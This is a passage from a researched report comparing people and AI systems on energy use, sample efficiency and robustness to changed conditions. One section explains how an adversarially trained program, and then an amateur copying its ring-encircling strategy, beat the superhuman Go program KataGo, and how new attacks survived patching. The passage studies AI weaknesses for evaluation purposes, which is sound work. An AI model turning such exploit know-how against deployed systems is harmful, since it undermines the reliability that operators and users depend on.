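The best measurements for office work come from Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*. They ran five freely available models on the 220 published GDPval tasks and measured the electricity the servers used, including on failed attempts. The strongest model, GLM 5.2, used 119 Wh per task, which is close to Bahi's estimate for a coding agent.

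GLM 5.2 saved experts an average of 1.64 hours per task, counting no time saved when its work was worse than the expert's. It used about 73 Wh for each hour saved. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, saved less time per task but used only about 26 Wh for each hour saved. Both energy figures are higher than the 20 Wh an expert's brain uses in an hour, but lower than the roughly 100 Wh the whole body uses.

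Those experts worked without AI. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI, the time saved per unit of energy fell by 65%. The model then used about 208 Wh for each hour saved, twice what an expert's body uses in an hour.

These figures leave out the time someone spends checking the model's work. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes per task, and GLM 5.2 saved only 98 minutes. Even if an employee checked faster than the graders, checking could use up much of the saving. A language model did the judging here, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

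Energy use also depends on the hardware. When Zeinali and colleagues ran another model on eight graphics processors instead of one, it finished 22% sooner but used more than three times as much energy. A company that pays for speed may therefore lose the energy advantage of a slower setup.

### Training a model and raising a person

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy that people and models use to learn. A human body uses about 100 watts, so it uses about 22 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 25 years. That is roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training GPT-3, the 2020 model on which OpenAI based the first version of ChatGPT, took 1,287 MWh, which is about what 59 people use in their first 25 years.

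The energy used to train a model is spread over every answer it gives. If GPT-3 gave 300 million answers, its training would add 4.3 Wh to each, about 13 times the energy used to generate a short chat answer. With 30 billion answers, training would add only 0.04 Wh to each. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, a rate that would reach 30 billion in a month.

Newer models take more energy to train. If a model took a hundred times as much energy to train as GPT-3 and answered a billion messages a day for a year, training would add about 0.35 Wh to each answer. This would double the energy used for a short answer but hardly change the total for an agent's task.

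A person can't spread the energy used in growing up over nearly as many tasks. Over a career of 80,000 working hours, 22 MWh comes to 275 Wh per hour. If someone answered a question every minute of that career, growing up would add 4.6 Wh to each answer, more than 13 times the energy a chatbot uses for a short answer.

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He said that a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained AI model and a trained person use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

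If the energy used in human evolution counts toward human thought, it counts toward AI too, because language models learned from text that people wrote. Parents don't raise children to answer questions, and children will use energy growing up whether or not chatbots exist. Altman's narrower claim is plausible for short answers, since a brain uses 0.34 Wh in about a minute. It is much less certain for agents. An agent that uses 150 Wh on a task uses less energy than a brain only if the person would need more than seven and a half hours.

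### Studies that found a huge advantage for AI

The largest claimed advantages for AI come from studies that count far more than the energy a person's brain uses. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared greenhouse gas emissions. They took the average American's annual emissions, including those from travel and heating, and attributed to writing the share that matched the hours spent on it. They assumed a speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine article had reported as Mark Twain's.

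By this method, a 250-word page causes about 1,400 grams of emissions if an American writes it and 180 grams if an Indian does. A ChatGPT request causes 2.2 grams, including 1.84 grams for its share of the training emissions, which are divided over 300 million requests. The study concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

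Those ratios leave out the emissions of the person using the AI. Tomlinson and colleagues mention that, by the same method, an American who spends a minute writing a request causes about 30 grams of emissions, far more than the AI does. With that minute included, a page written by an American causes about 43 times the emissions of a page written by AI. If the AI's page also needed 20 extra minutes of editing, the ratio would be only a little over two.

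Some of the same researchers used a narrower measure later that year. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, counted only the electricity that people use at home. They compared a person who takes 100 minutes to write a 500-word page with the language model Llama-3-70B, which they estimated would use 19.5 Wh. The choice of what to charge to the person changes the ratio enormously:

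| What the writer is charged for | Energy for 100 minutes | Compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 33 Wh | 1.7 times |
| Home electricity, India | 66 Wh | 3.4 times |
| Whole body | 167 Wh | 8.5 times |
| Home electricity, United States | 850 Wh | 44 times |
| All energy use, United States | 16,800 Wh | 860 times |

The brain and body rows use the 20 and 100 watts from earlier, and the other rows come from Ren and colleagues. The last row somewhat exaggerates the person's share because it is based on the energy in fuel before power stations turn it into electricity, while the AI's figure is based only on the electricity.

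The 19.5 Wh figure for the AI is probably far too high. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a later model of the same size uses about 0.09 Wh for a 300-token answer, so a 500-word page would take about 0.2 Wh. Every ratio in the table would then be about a hundred times larger. If the AI's first draft is good enough, it would use much less energy than even the person's brain alone.

Programming can give the opposite result, because difficult problems take more reasoning and more attempts. *A Comparative Study of AI and Human Programming on Environmental Sustainability* (2025) found that GPT-4-class models caused 5 to 19 times the emissions of a human programmer on the same task (reported in Vaughan, 2026, *The Carbon Footprint of Coding Agents*). Smaller models could come close to the human level when they succeeded, but they failed more often and had to try again.

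Estimates for today's coding agents are too uncertain to show whether they use more energy than a person for the same task. Vaughan cites 2,140 Wh for each change an agent makes to a program, 14 times Bahi's figure for a delegated task. Vaughan also notes that estimates from similar tools for measuring AI's energy use can differ by a factor of 19 for the same request.

### Would the person have used the energy anyway?

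The main objection to all these comparisons is that people keep eating, breathing and heating their homes whether or not AI does their work. Even the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as when it is thinking hard. If AI writes a page, its electricity adds to the world's energy use, because the writer still uses the same 33 or 850 Wh.

Ren and colleagues reply that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life, and that the energy the person uses during those hours should be counted as part of the work. This is a reasonable way to measure how much energy a society devotes to a task. But it doesn't show that switching to AI would save that energy, since the person will use it whether or not they do the task.

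AI saves the writer time, which can go into writing more pages. Suppose a writer and a laptop together use 130 watts, counting the writer's whole body. In five hours they use 650 Wh and produce three pages. If AI drafts each page, using 20 Wh per draft, the writer needs only 20 minutes per page and finishes 15 pages in the same five hours. Energy use per page falls from 217 to 63 Wh, but total energy use rises by 46%, to 950 Wh.

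Total energy use would fall only if the writer finished sooner and switched something off. If a laptop uses 30 watts, turning it off 100 minutes early saves 50 Wh, which is more than the 20 Wh used for an AI draft. To offset an agent that used 150 Wh, the writer would have to turn the laptop off five hours early. The writer could also spend the free time on something that uses more energy than writing, such as driving.

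Agents can add a lot to one person's energy use. The programmer Simon Couch estimated that a day of coding with agents used 1,300 Wh of electricity (Hunner, 2026). That is more than half of the energy a human body uses in a day, and Couch's body still needed its usual amount. It is also about 3.7% of daily US electricity use per person.

For society as a whole, the number of tasks may matter more than the energy each one takes. Bahi calculates that a billion short chat answers a day would need only about 14 megawatts of continuous power. If a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to agents and asked for 20 short answers, the AI systems would need about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centers are expected to use in 2026. The bodies of those billion people use about 100 gigawatts, whether or not they use agents.

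## How much data and practice does each need to learn?

By age five, a child has heard roughly 6 to 60 million words and speaks fluently. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is hundreds of thousands to millions of times as much language. The gap is much smaller in video games, where the best AI systems now score about as well as a professional player on a typical game after two hours of practice. A trained model can also learn some new tasks from a few examples.

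Sample efficiency describes how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If a trainee spots damaged parts 95% of the time after seeing 50 examples, and a program needs 5,000 examples to do as well, the trainee is 100 times as sample-efficient. The comparison has to use the same level for both, because the last few points of accuracy often take most of the examples.

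An AI model learns during training, when the developer's software adjusts its parameters. It can also learn within a task, when the parameters stay fixed and the model works from the examples and results it sees there. The move counts in ARC-AGI-3 measure learning within a task. Training is closer to a person's upbringing, so it makes little sense to compare training data with the afternoon someone spends on a new game.

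### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on the home, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is 16.5 trillion words at two tokens per word.

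| Person | Words so far | V4-Pro's training text compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5, hears little speech | 6 million | 2.8 million times |
| Age 5, hears a lot | 60 million | 275,000 times |
| Age 20, hears little and rarely reads | 30 million | 550,000 times |
| Age 20, hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 41,000 times |

These ratios are rough. Written English often takes fewer than two tokens per word, which would make the ratios up to about 50% larger. They also depend on the model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, a quarter of DeepSeek's figure. The plausible range for a five-year-old is therefore about 70,000 to 2.8 million times. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret.

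The gap has grown since 2023, when Frank estimated it at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The larger of the two training sets in that comparison had a trillion tokens.

The ratios compare how much language V4-Pro and a five-year-old have received, not how much each needs to reach the same level. V4-Pro can write programs and explain tax law, which a five-year-old can't do. To find out how much each needs, researchers have to train a model on as many words as a child receives and see what it can do.

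### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that the top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and their combined judgments reach 96%. Adults are a reasonable reference because studies suggest that by age five, after about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

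On this test, a model trained on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard scores within a few points of an adult. Developers usually run the text through the model three to ten times, so it gets more practice than the word count suggests. With ten passes, a model trained on 100 million words processes a billion, which is 20 times what the child heard but still far less than 275,000 times.

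The models do much worse on rarer kinds of grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. Models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions.

Language models trained on little text are even weaker at knowledge of the world than at grammar. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what young children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said at home. With all 2.8 million tokens, the best model scored 67% on a simple grammar test, but every model stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, on a test of telling plausible everyday situations from implausible ones. A child can learn that cups fall by dropping them, without being told, but a language model has to learn such facts from text, which may be one reason it needs so much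 of it.

Progress on the 100-million-word version of the challenge has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry beat the best earlier model on the language tests. The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The model in Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led that track when they submitted it, 11 points above the organizers' baseline. They achieved this partly by summarizing the English training text and translating it into the other two languages. A child has no such help, and the translator, human or machine, has already learned the languages from other data.

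### Children learn faster as they go

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, using vocabulary checklists that their parents had filled in. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age, t:

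odds ∝ t^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, doubling the child's experience doubles the odds. If κ is higher, each new month of listening adds more than the month before. Frank's estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, which is odds of 1 to 9. With κ at 10.6, the odds at 24 months are (24/18)^10.6 ≈ 21 times as high, and the chance is about 70%. With κ at 1, the chance at 24 months would be only 13%.

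Frank then trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ was about 1. They improved steadily but never began to learn faster. These were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design, so newer models might behave differently. The children's κ also reflects more than learning from words, since their brains and pronunciation mature over the same months.

### Practice in Go and Atari

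Games allow a cleaner comparison because humans and AI systems can play the same game and researchers can measure how much each has practiced. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used two sets of game-playing systems as case studies.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues charted the playing strength of DeepMind's Go programs, the computation each used, and the strength of the human players each learned from. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, used less computation than the first AlphaGo and played better, so it dominated the older program. Its successor, AlphaZero, was not on the Pareto surface, but the researchers still considered it a breakthrough because it also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

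AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it needed a great deal of practice, which it got by playing against itself. The chart excludes those games, so readers can't use it to compare AlphaGo Zero's sample efficiency with a person's. Practice games in Go require only computation because a computer can simulate the board perfectly.

The other case study covers about 20 systems that learned Atari games from the screen. The chart plots their scores against computation, which developers mostly ignored at first and later tried to reduce. Again it leaves out practice, but that is easy to work out for Atari. A common training allowance is 200 million frames of play per game, as *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes. A game shows 60 frames a second, so this comes to:

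200,000,000 / (60 × 3,600) ≈ 926 hours

The AI systems had 39 days of nonstop play. The human reference scores come from a professional player (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026) who practiced each game for about two hours (*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so the AI systems had more than 400 times as much practice.

A later test, Atari 100K, gives AI the same two hours. It allows 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours, on each of 26 games. Researchers put the results on a common scale:

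score = (AI − random play) / (human − random play)

On this test, random play scores 0 and the professional scores 1. A program called BBF passed human level in 2023. EfficientZero V2 held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five copies of BBF by averaging their predictions (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). The combination scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single copy. Both scores are averages of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games don't skew them, and both come from a setting that uses less computation than BBF's best.

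A score of 0.96 sounds like near parity on every game, but the results varied enormously:

| Game | Combined program's score (professional = 1) |
|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9.2 |
| Breakout | 6.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 0.03 |
| Private Eye | 0.0005 |

The program beat the professional on ten of the 26 games and lost on the other 16. The test leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, which probably helps the program.

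These programs need less practice partly because they train more on each move they play. DQN, an early Atari system, updated its network once every four moves. BBF at its best setting makes eight updates per move, reusing stored play many times. Combining five copies took about eight times as much computation as one. The extra computation is worthwhile if it is easier to obtain than more play.

### Should evolution count as practice?

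One objection to all these comparisons is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and Frank lists this first among the possible explanations of why children learn so efficiently. If those years count as training, people may have had far more of it than any AI.

However, inheritance can't substitute for trillions of words. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. V4-Pro's training text takes up about 130 terabytes at four bytes per token, more than 170,000 times as much. No gene contains the word "cup", so a child has to learn it from experience. Evolution could instead pass on a good way of learning, along with some expectations about objects and people.

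Frank's other explanations are that children also see and touch things, and that adults talk with them rather than at them. The BabyLM challenge has tested rough versions of both. Its 2025 track for models that learn from pictures as well as text drew one entry, which did worse than the organizers' models. Models that learned by interacting with a larger model generally did worse than those trained only on a text corpus. Neither result rules out Frank's explanations, because captioned pictures and a chatbot's corrections are poor substitutes for a child's experience. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing encyclopedia text with speech to children made no consistent difference, so simpler sentences alone don't seem to explain the gap.

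Whether to count evolution depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know whether the brain's learning method is better than a neural network's should count it, because some of what looks like fast learning may be inherited. An employer who wants to know whether a person or an AI system will learn to use a new machine sooner can ignore it. The employer doesn't pay for human evolution, or for the centuries of writing that AI companies train on.

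### Sharing one training run among many tasks

Another objection is that all of a model's uses share its training data, just as they share its training costs. The formula that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use for money works for data too:

data per task = D / n + e

Here D is the shared training data, n is the number of tasks that share it, and e is the extra data each task needs.

Take a well-read 20-year-old who has met 400 million words and goes on to do 80,000 tasks, one for each hour of a career. That is 5,000 words per task. For V4-Pro, leaving out e:

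| Tasks that share the training | Words of training per task |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.5 million |
| 1 billion | 16,500 |
| 3.3 billion | 5,000 |
| 100 billion | 165 |

The model catches up with the person at 3.3 billion tasks. At a billion tasks a day, the rate at which ChatGPT was receiving messages in late 2024, that would take just over three days. The objection is therefore right for a widely used model, and the size of the training set is a poor reason to call AI inefficient.

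The result changes if n counts different skills instead of uses. If the person and the model each have 1,000 skills, the person needed 400,000 words per skill and the model needed 16.5 billion. A company that buys answers should count uses, but someone who wants to know how well the system learns should count skills.

Sharing also doesn't reduce e. If a program needs 10,000 scans to recognize a disease and only 400 people have it, sharing the program with a billion users won't supply the missing scans.

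### Learning from a few examples

A trained model may not need those 10,000 scans. It can often do a task its developers never prepared it for if its instructions include a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually need. So AI no longer always needs more experience than people to learn within a task.

Models need a lot of training data before they can learn from a prompt, though. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test BabyLM models on some tasks with prompts alone, without extra training for each task, but found that the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At two tokens per word, that is 25 to 50 times what a five-year-old has heard.

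Special training may lower that number. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a model practises learning words from a few example sentences. The training sets had 5.8 and 7.8 million tokens, about as much as a child hears in a year. But learning a new word is a much narrower skill than learning a new game.

A model loses what it learns during a task when the task ends, unless the harness saves notes or the developer trains the model again. A new employee who learns how a company files its invoices still remembers how the next day.

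### When sample efficiency matters in practice

Sample efficiency matters most when each example is expensive, dangerous or slow to collect. Suppose every trial on a new factory machine wastes $50 of material. A person who needs 20 trials wastes $1,000, and a program that needs 2,000 wastes $100,000. If an accurate simulator can run a trial for a tenth of a cent, the program's practice costs $2, and its poor sample efficiency hardly matters. But new equipment often has no accurate simulator, and a real machine can't run faster than real time. A robot that needed 926 hours of practice would keep the machine busy for about 39 days.

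How many cases an AI system needs to learn to recognize a rare disease depends on how it learns. A program that learns only from labelled scans may never get enough examples. A general model trained on medical textbooks might recognize the disease from a written description and two or three cases, much as a doctor would, but the hospital would need some of its few remaining cases to test whether it can.

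Private data raises a similar problem. A law firm with 200 old contracts can't train a language model from scratch on them, but it can give a trained model several of them as examples. If confidentiality rules forbid this, the model can't learn from the contracts at all, while the firm's lawyers can read all 200.

Huge numbers of examples already exist for translating common languages or writing ordinary programs, and the developer has already paid for the training. A customer who wants a letter translated therefore has no reason to care that the model was trained on more text than any person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

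## Does an AI advantage survive a change of conditions?

In 2020, an image-recognition model beat two of five trained people on a standard set of photographs but scored below all five on newly collected photographs of the same kind. Newer models are much less affected by such changes, and the best of them lose hardly any accuracy on some altered tests. But a system that performs well on average can still have a serious weakness. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any professional, has lost to an amateur who had learned one trick.

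### Test both sides, before and after

To find out whether an AI advantage survives a change of conditions, researchers have to test both people and machines before and after the change. Suppose a model scores 90% on an exam and doctors score 85%, but the model's score falls to 75% after researchers reword the questions. If the doctors' score falls to 70%, the new wording is harder for both and the model has kept its lead, but if the doctors score 84%, they are now ahead.

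Many studies test only AI under changed conditions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on pictures distorted in 49 ways. Some distortions lowered scores by up to 34 percentage points, and even a light "glass blur" lowered them by about 8 points on average. Without human scores on the same pictures, we can't tell whether people would have lost less.

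Other studies test both people and AI models, but only on altered material. Two from November 2026 reached different results. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tested recognition of an object's shape in pictures with competing content. People chose the right one of ten labels 69.9% of the time, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.3% on the same pictures and GPT-6 Luna scored 51.6%. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether a viewer can combine local cues into a whole. People recognized about 67% of the targets, and none of three models got above 30%. These scores compare people and models on altered pictures, but they don't show how much worse either did than on ordinary ones.

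### New photographs of the same things

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used for years to compare vision models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) added a human comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the categories, which include 118 breeds of dog, and then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set in shuffled order. They could consult a labelling guide and 100 examples of each category, and the task took them about 36 hours. Because many photographs show several things, any valid label counted as correct.

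| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Second model | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |

The best model's error rate rose from 4.5% to 10.4%, while every person stayed within one percentage point of their earlier score. Three of the five people had seen the test photographs while preparing the answer key, although they then took a six-month break. The other two had never seen them, and their scores changed just as little.

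*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that most of the drop on ImageNetV2 comes from accepting only one label per photograph. Across the 315 models it analyzed, the drop shrank when any valid label counted. This difference in scoring may explain why Recht and colleagues found a larger drop than Shankar and colleagues, but it can't easily explain the 5 to 8 points that models still lost when Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label.

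### Distorted pictures and odd angles

In 2018, people were far better than neural networks at recognizing distorted pictures, but by 2021 the best networks had caught up. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Training on more pictures helped more than any change in design.

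People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, then a pattern that cut short further processing. This made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, but people looking at a damaged photograph can usually take longer.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares how well people and models chose between two possible names for each of 51 objects, shown upright and then rotated. With no time limit, people scored 98.0% on upright objects and 98.9% on rotated ones, taking about two seconds per picture. Networks built only for vision were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them scored 70.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. When people saw the pictures for 0.15 seconds or less, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to nearly the networks' level.

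Most of the vision-language models also did much worse on rotated objects. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 97.7%, so at least one model from 2024 was about as robust to rotation as people are.

More training data can make a model sturdier, but it can also make the test less unfamiliar. Blurred and grainy photographs are common on the web, so a model trained on billions of web images has already seen such damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One scatters small pieces of other pictures over the image like stickers, and another brightens and darkens its squares like a checkerboard. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and then chose from 16 categories. The table gives the percentage correct on all six distortions and on three of them:

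| | All six | Glitches | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best vision model | 67.5 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

Li and colleagues give no human score for undistorted pictures, so the study doesn't fully pass the both-sides test. But sorting undistorted pictures into only 16 categories is easy for both people and models, so neither could lead by much. The distortions therefore probably caused the best model's 20-point lead over the average person.

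Some of that lead may come from the background. At the strongest setting, stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used whatever background was still visible. A model that recognizes a boat by the water around it could fail on a boat in a garage.

An AI lead can also disappear as the same distortion gets stronger. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the images from Geirhos and colleagues, some of which come in both clear and damaged versions. Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, but people were often more accurate on heavily blurred ones, even though they had only a fifth of a second to look.

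### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, and Lee later called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". But in 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine defeated KataGo, a stronger program than AlphaGo, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

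*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), even though amateurs easily beat the second program. One of the researchers then learned to play its strategy without a computer and won convincingly against several top Go programs.

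The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluation of a position with a search through possible continuations. The network rates the threatened ring as safe, so the search rarely explores moves that would rescue it. Even examining 10 million positions per move did not reliably prevent the loss. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same weakness rarely exploits it, so training did little to correct the mistake.

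The reason the network misjudges rings in particular is less clear. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points step by step. One hypothesis is that information traveling around a ring returns to its starting point and the network counts the same escape routes twice. But *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation.

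KataGo's developers added positions from the attacks to its training. This stopped the original attack, but new versions worked. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports that its win rate fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after further training, the May 2024 network still lost 56% of games to another attacker while examining 65,536 positions per move. Researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason.

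KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it would beat the best people in ordinary games. But it doesn't judge every position better than people do, since a human player can easily handle the positions that defeat it.

Player ratings don't show this kind of weakness. Each player has one number, and the player with the higher number is expected to win most games. No set of ratings can fit the results here, because KataGo beats amateurs in ordinary play, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

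### Rewording questions for language models

Letter puzzles are a simple way to test whether a language model can apply a rule in unfamiliar conditions. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Researchers can keep the rule but scramble the alphabet. If the new order begins m, q, a, t, then "mqa" becomes "mqt".

In a 2024 experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, people solved analogy problems about equally well with normal and altered alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply with the altered ones. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replied that GPT-4's trouble was with counting positions in the new alphabet, not with analogies. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to do the counting, it matched the people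 in a new experiment. The people had no such program, though, so the result is better evidence of what GPT-4 can do with tools than of whether the original comparison was unfair.

The best newer models have largely closed this gap. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% when letters moved one step and 97.3% when they moved two. It could score at most 100% with the normal alphabet, so scrambling lowered its score on the one-step puzzles by less than a point. People in the earlier experiment had solved 51.5% of the two-step puzzles. Four of the five models beat that figure, but GLM-5.3 solved only 29.5%, down from 58.7% on the one-step puzzles.

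Medical cases give a more practical test. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the cases, changing or removing the patient's gender in some versions and making the patient sound more emotional or hesitant in others. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

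On the original cases, GPT-4o's answers matched the correct ones 91.7% of the time, and the physicians' answers did 90.5% of the time. When the patient used more colorful language, GPT-4o's score fell by 10.1 points, much more than the physicians' did, which erased its 1.2-point lead.

A rewrite might accidentally change something that matters medically. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. Accuracy changed as follows, on average across the rewrites:

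| | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The comparison favors the physicians in two ways. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of three physicians had said about the original case, and choosing cases where physicians' majority view stayed the same makes physicians look consistent. These biases could partly explain the smaller drops, but they are unlikely to explain losses of 13 or 14 points.

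These are also old models by the standards of late 2026. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, newer models scored almost perfectly on both published and newly written questions, with no detectable difference between the two sets. This is evidence that they hadn't merely memorized published answers. But writing new questions of the usual kind is a smaller change than rewriting a patient's story, and a test can't reveal much of a difference when every model scores almost perfectly.

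Another common alteration replaces the correct option in a medical exam question with "None of the other answers". Bedi and colleagues found in 2025 that this substantially lowered language models' accuracy (cited by Gourabathina and colleagues). The change may well make the question harder for doctors too. A doctor who half remembers the right drug can pick it from a list, but has to rule out every listed drug to choose "None of the other answers".

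Shuffling the answer options is a milder change because it removes no information. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, five models averaged above 80% on exams with shuffled options, and OpenAI's o1-preview beat the majority vote of a group of medical physicists.

The drop has therefore shrunk in the best models on some tests, but users can't assume it has gone. Models from the same year differed widely on the letter puzzles, and researchers still need to repeat the triage test with current models and compare the results with the same physicians' answers.

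### When a program moves to another hospital

In medicine, conditions already differ between hospitals, which use different scanners, treat different patients and order X-rays for different reasons.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health to train a program to detect pneumonia. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the program gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it about 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, it did so about 82% of the time.

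The program had probably learned to use signs of where an X-ray came from, which were no help in Indiana. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program that could tell the two sources apart would therefore do fairly well without recognizing pneumonia, and networks in the study identified the source almost perfectly.

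The study did not have radiologists read X-rays from all three places, so it can't show that they would have kept their accuracy. It does show that a hospital shouldn't rely on a program's score from somewhere else. Before buying such a program, the hospital could run it on a few hundred of its own past cases and compare the results with its radiologists' readings.

### What counts as a fair change?

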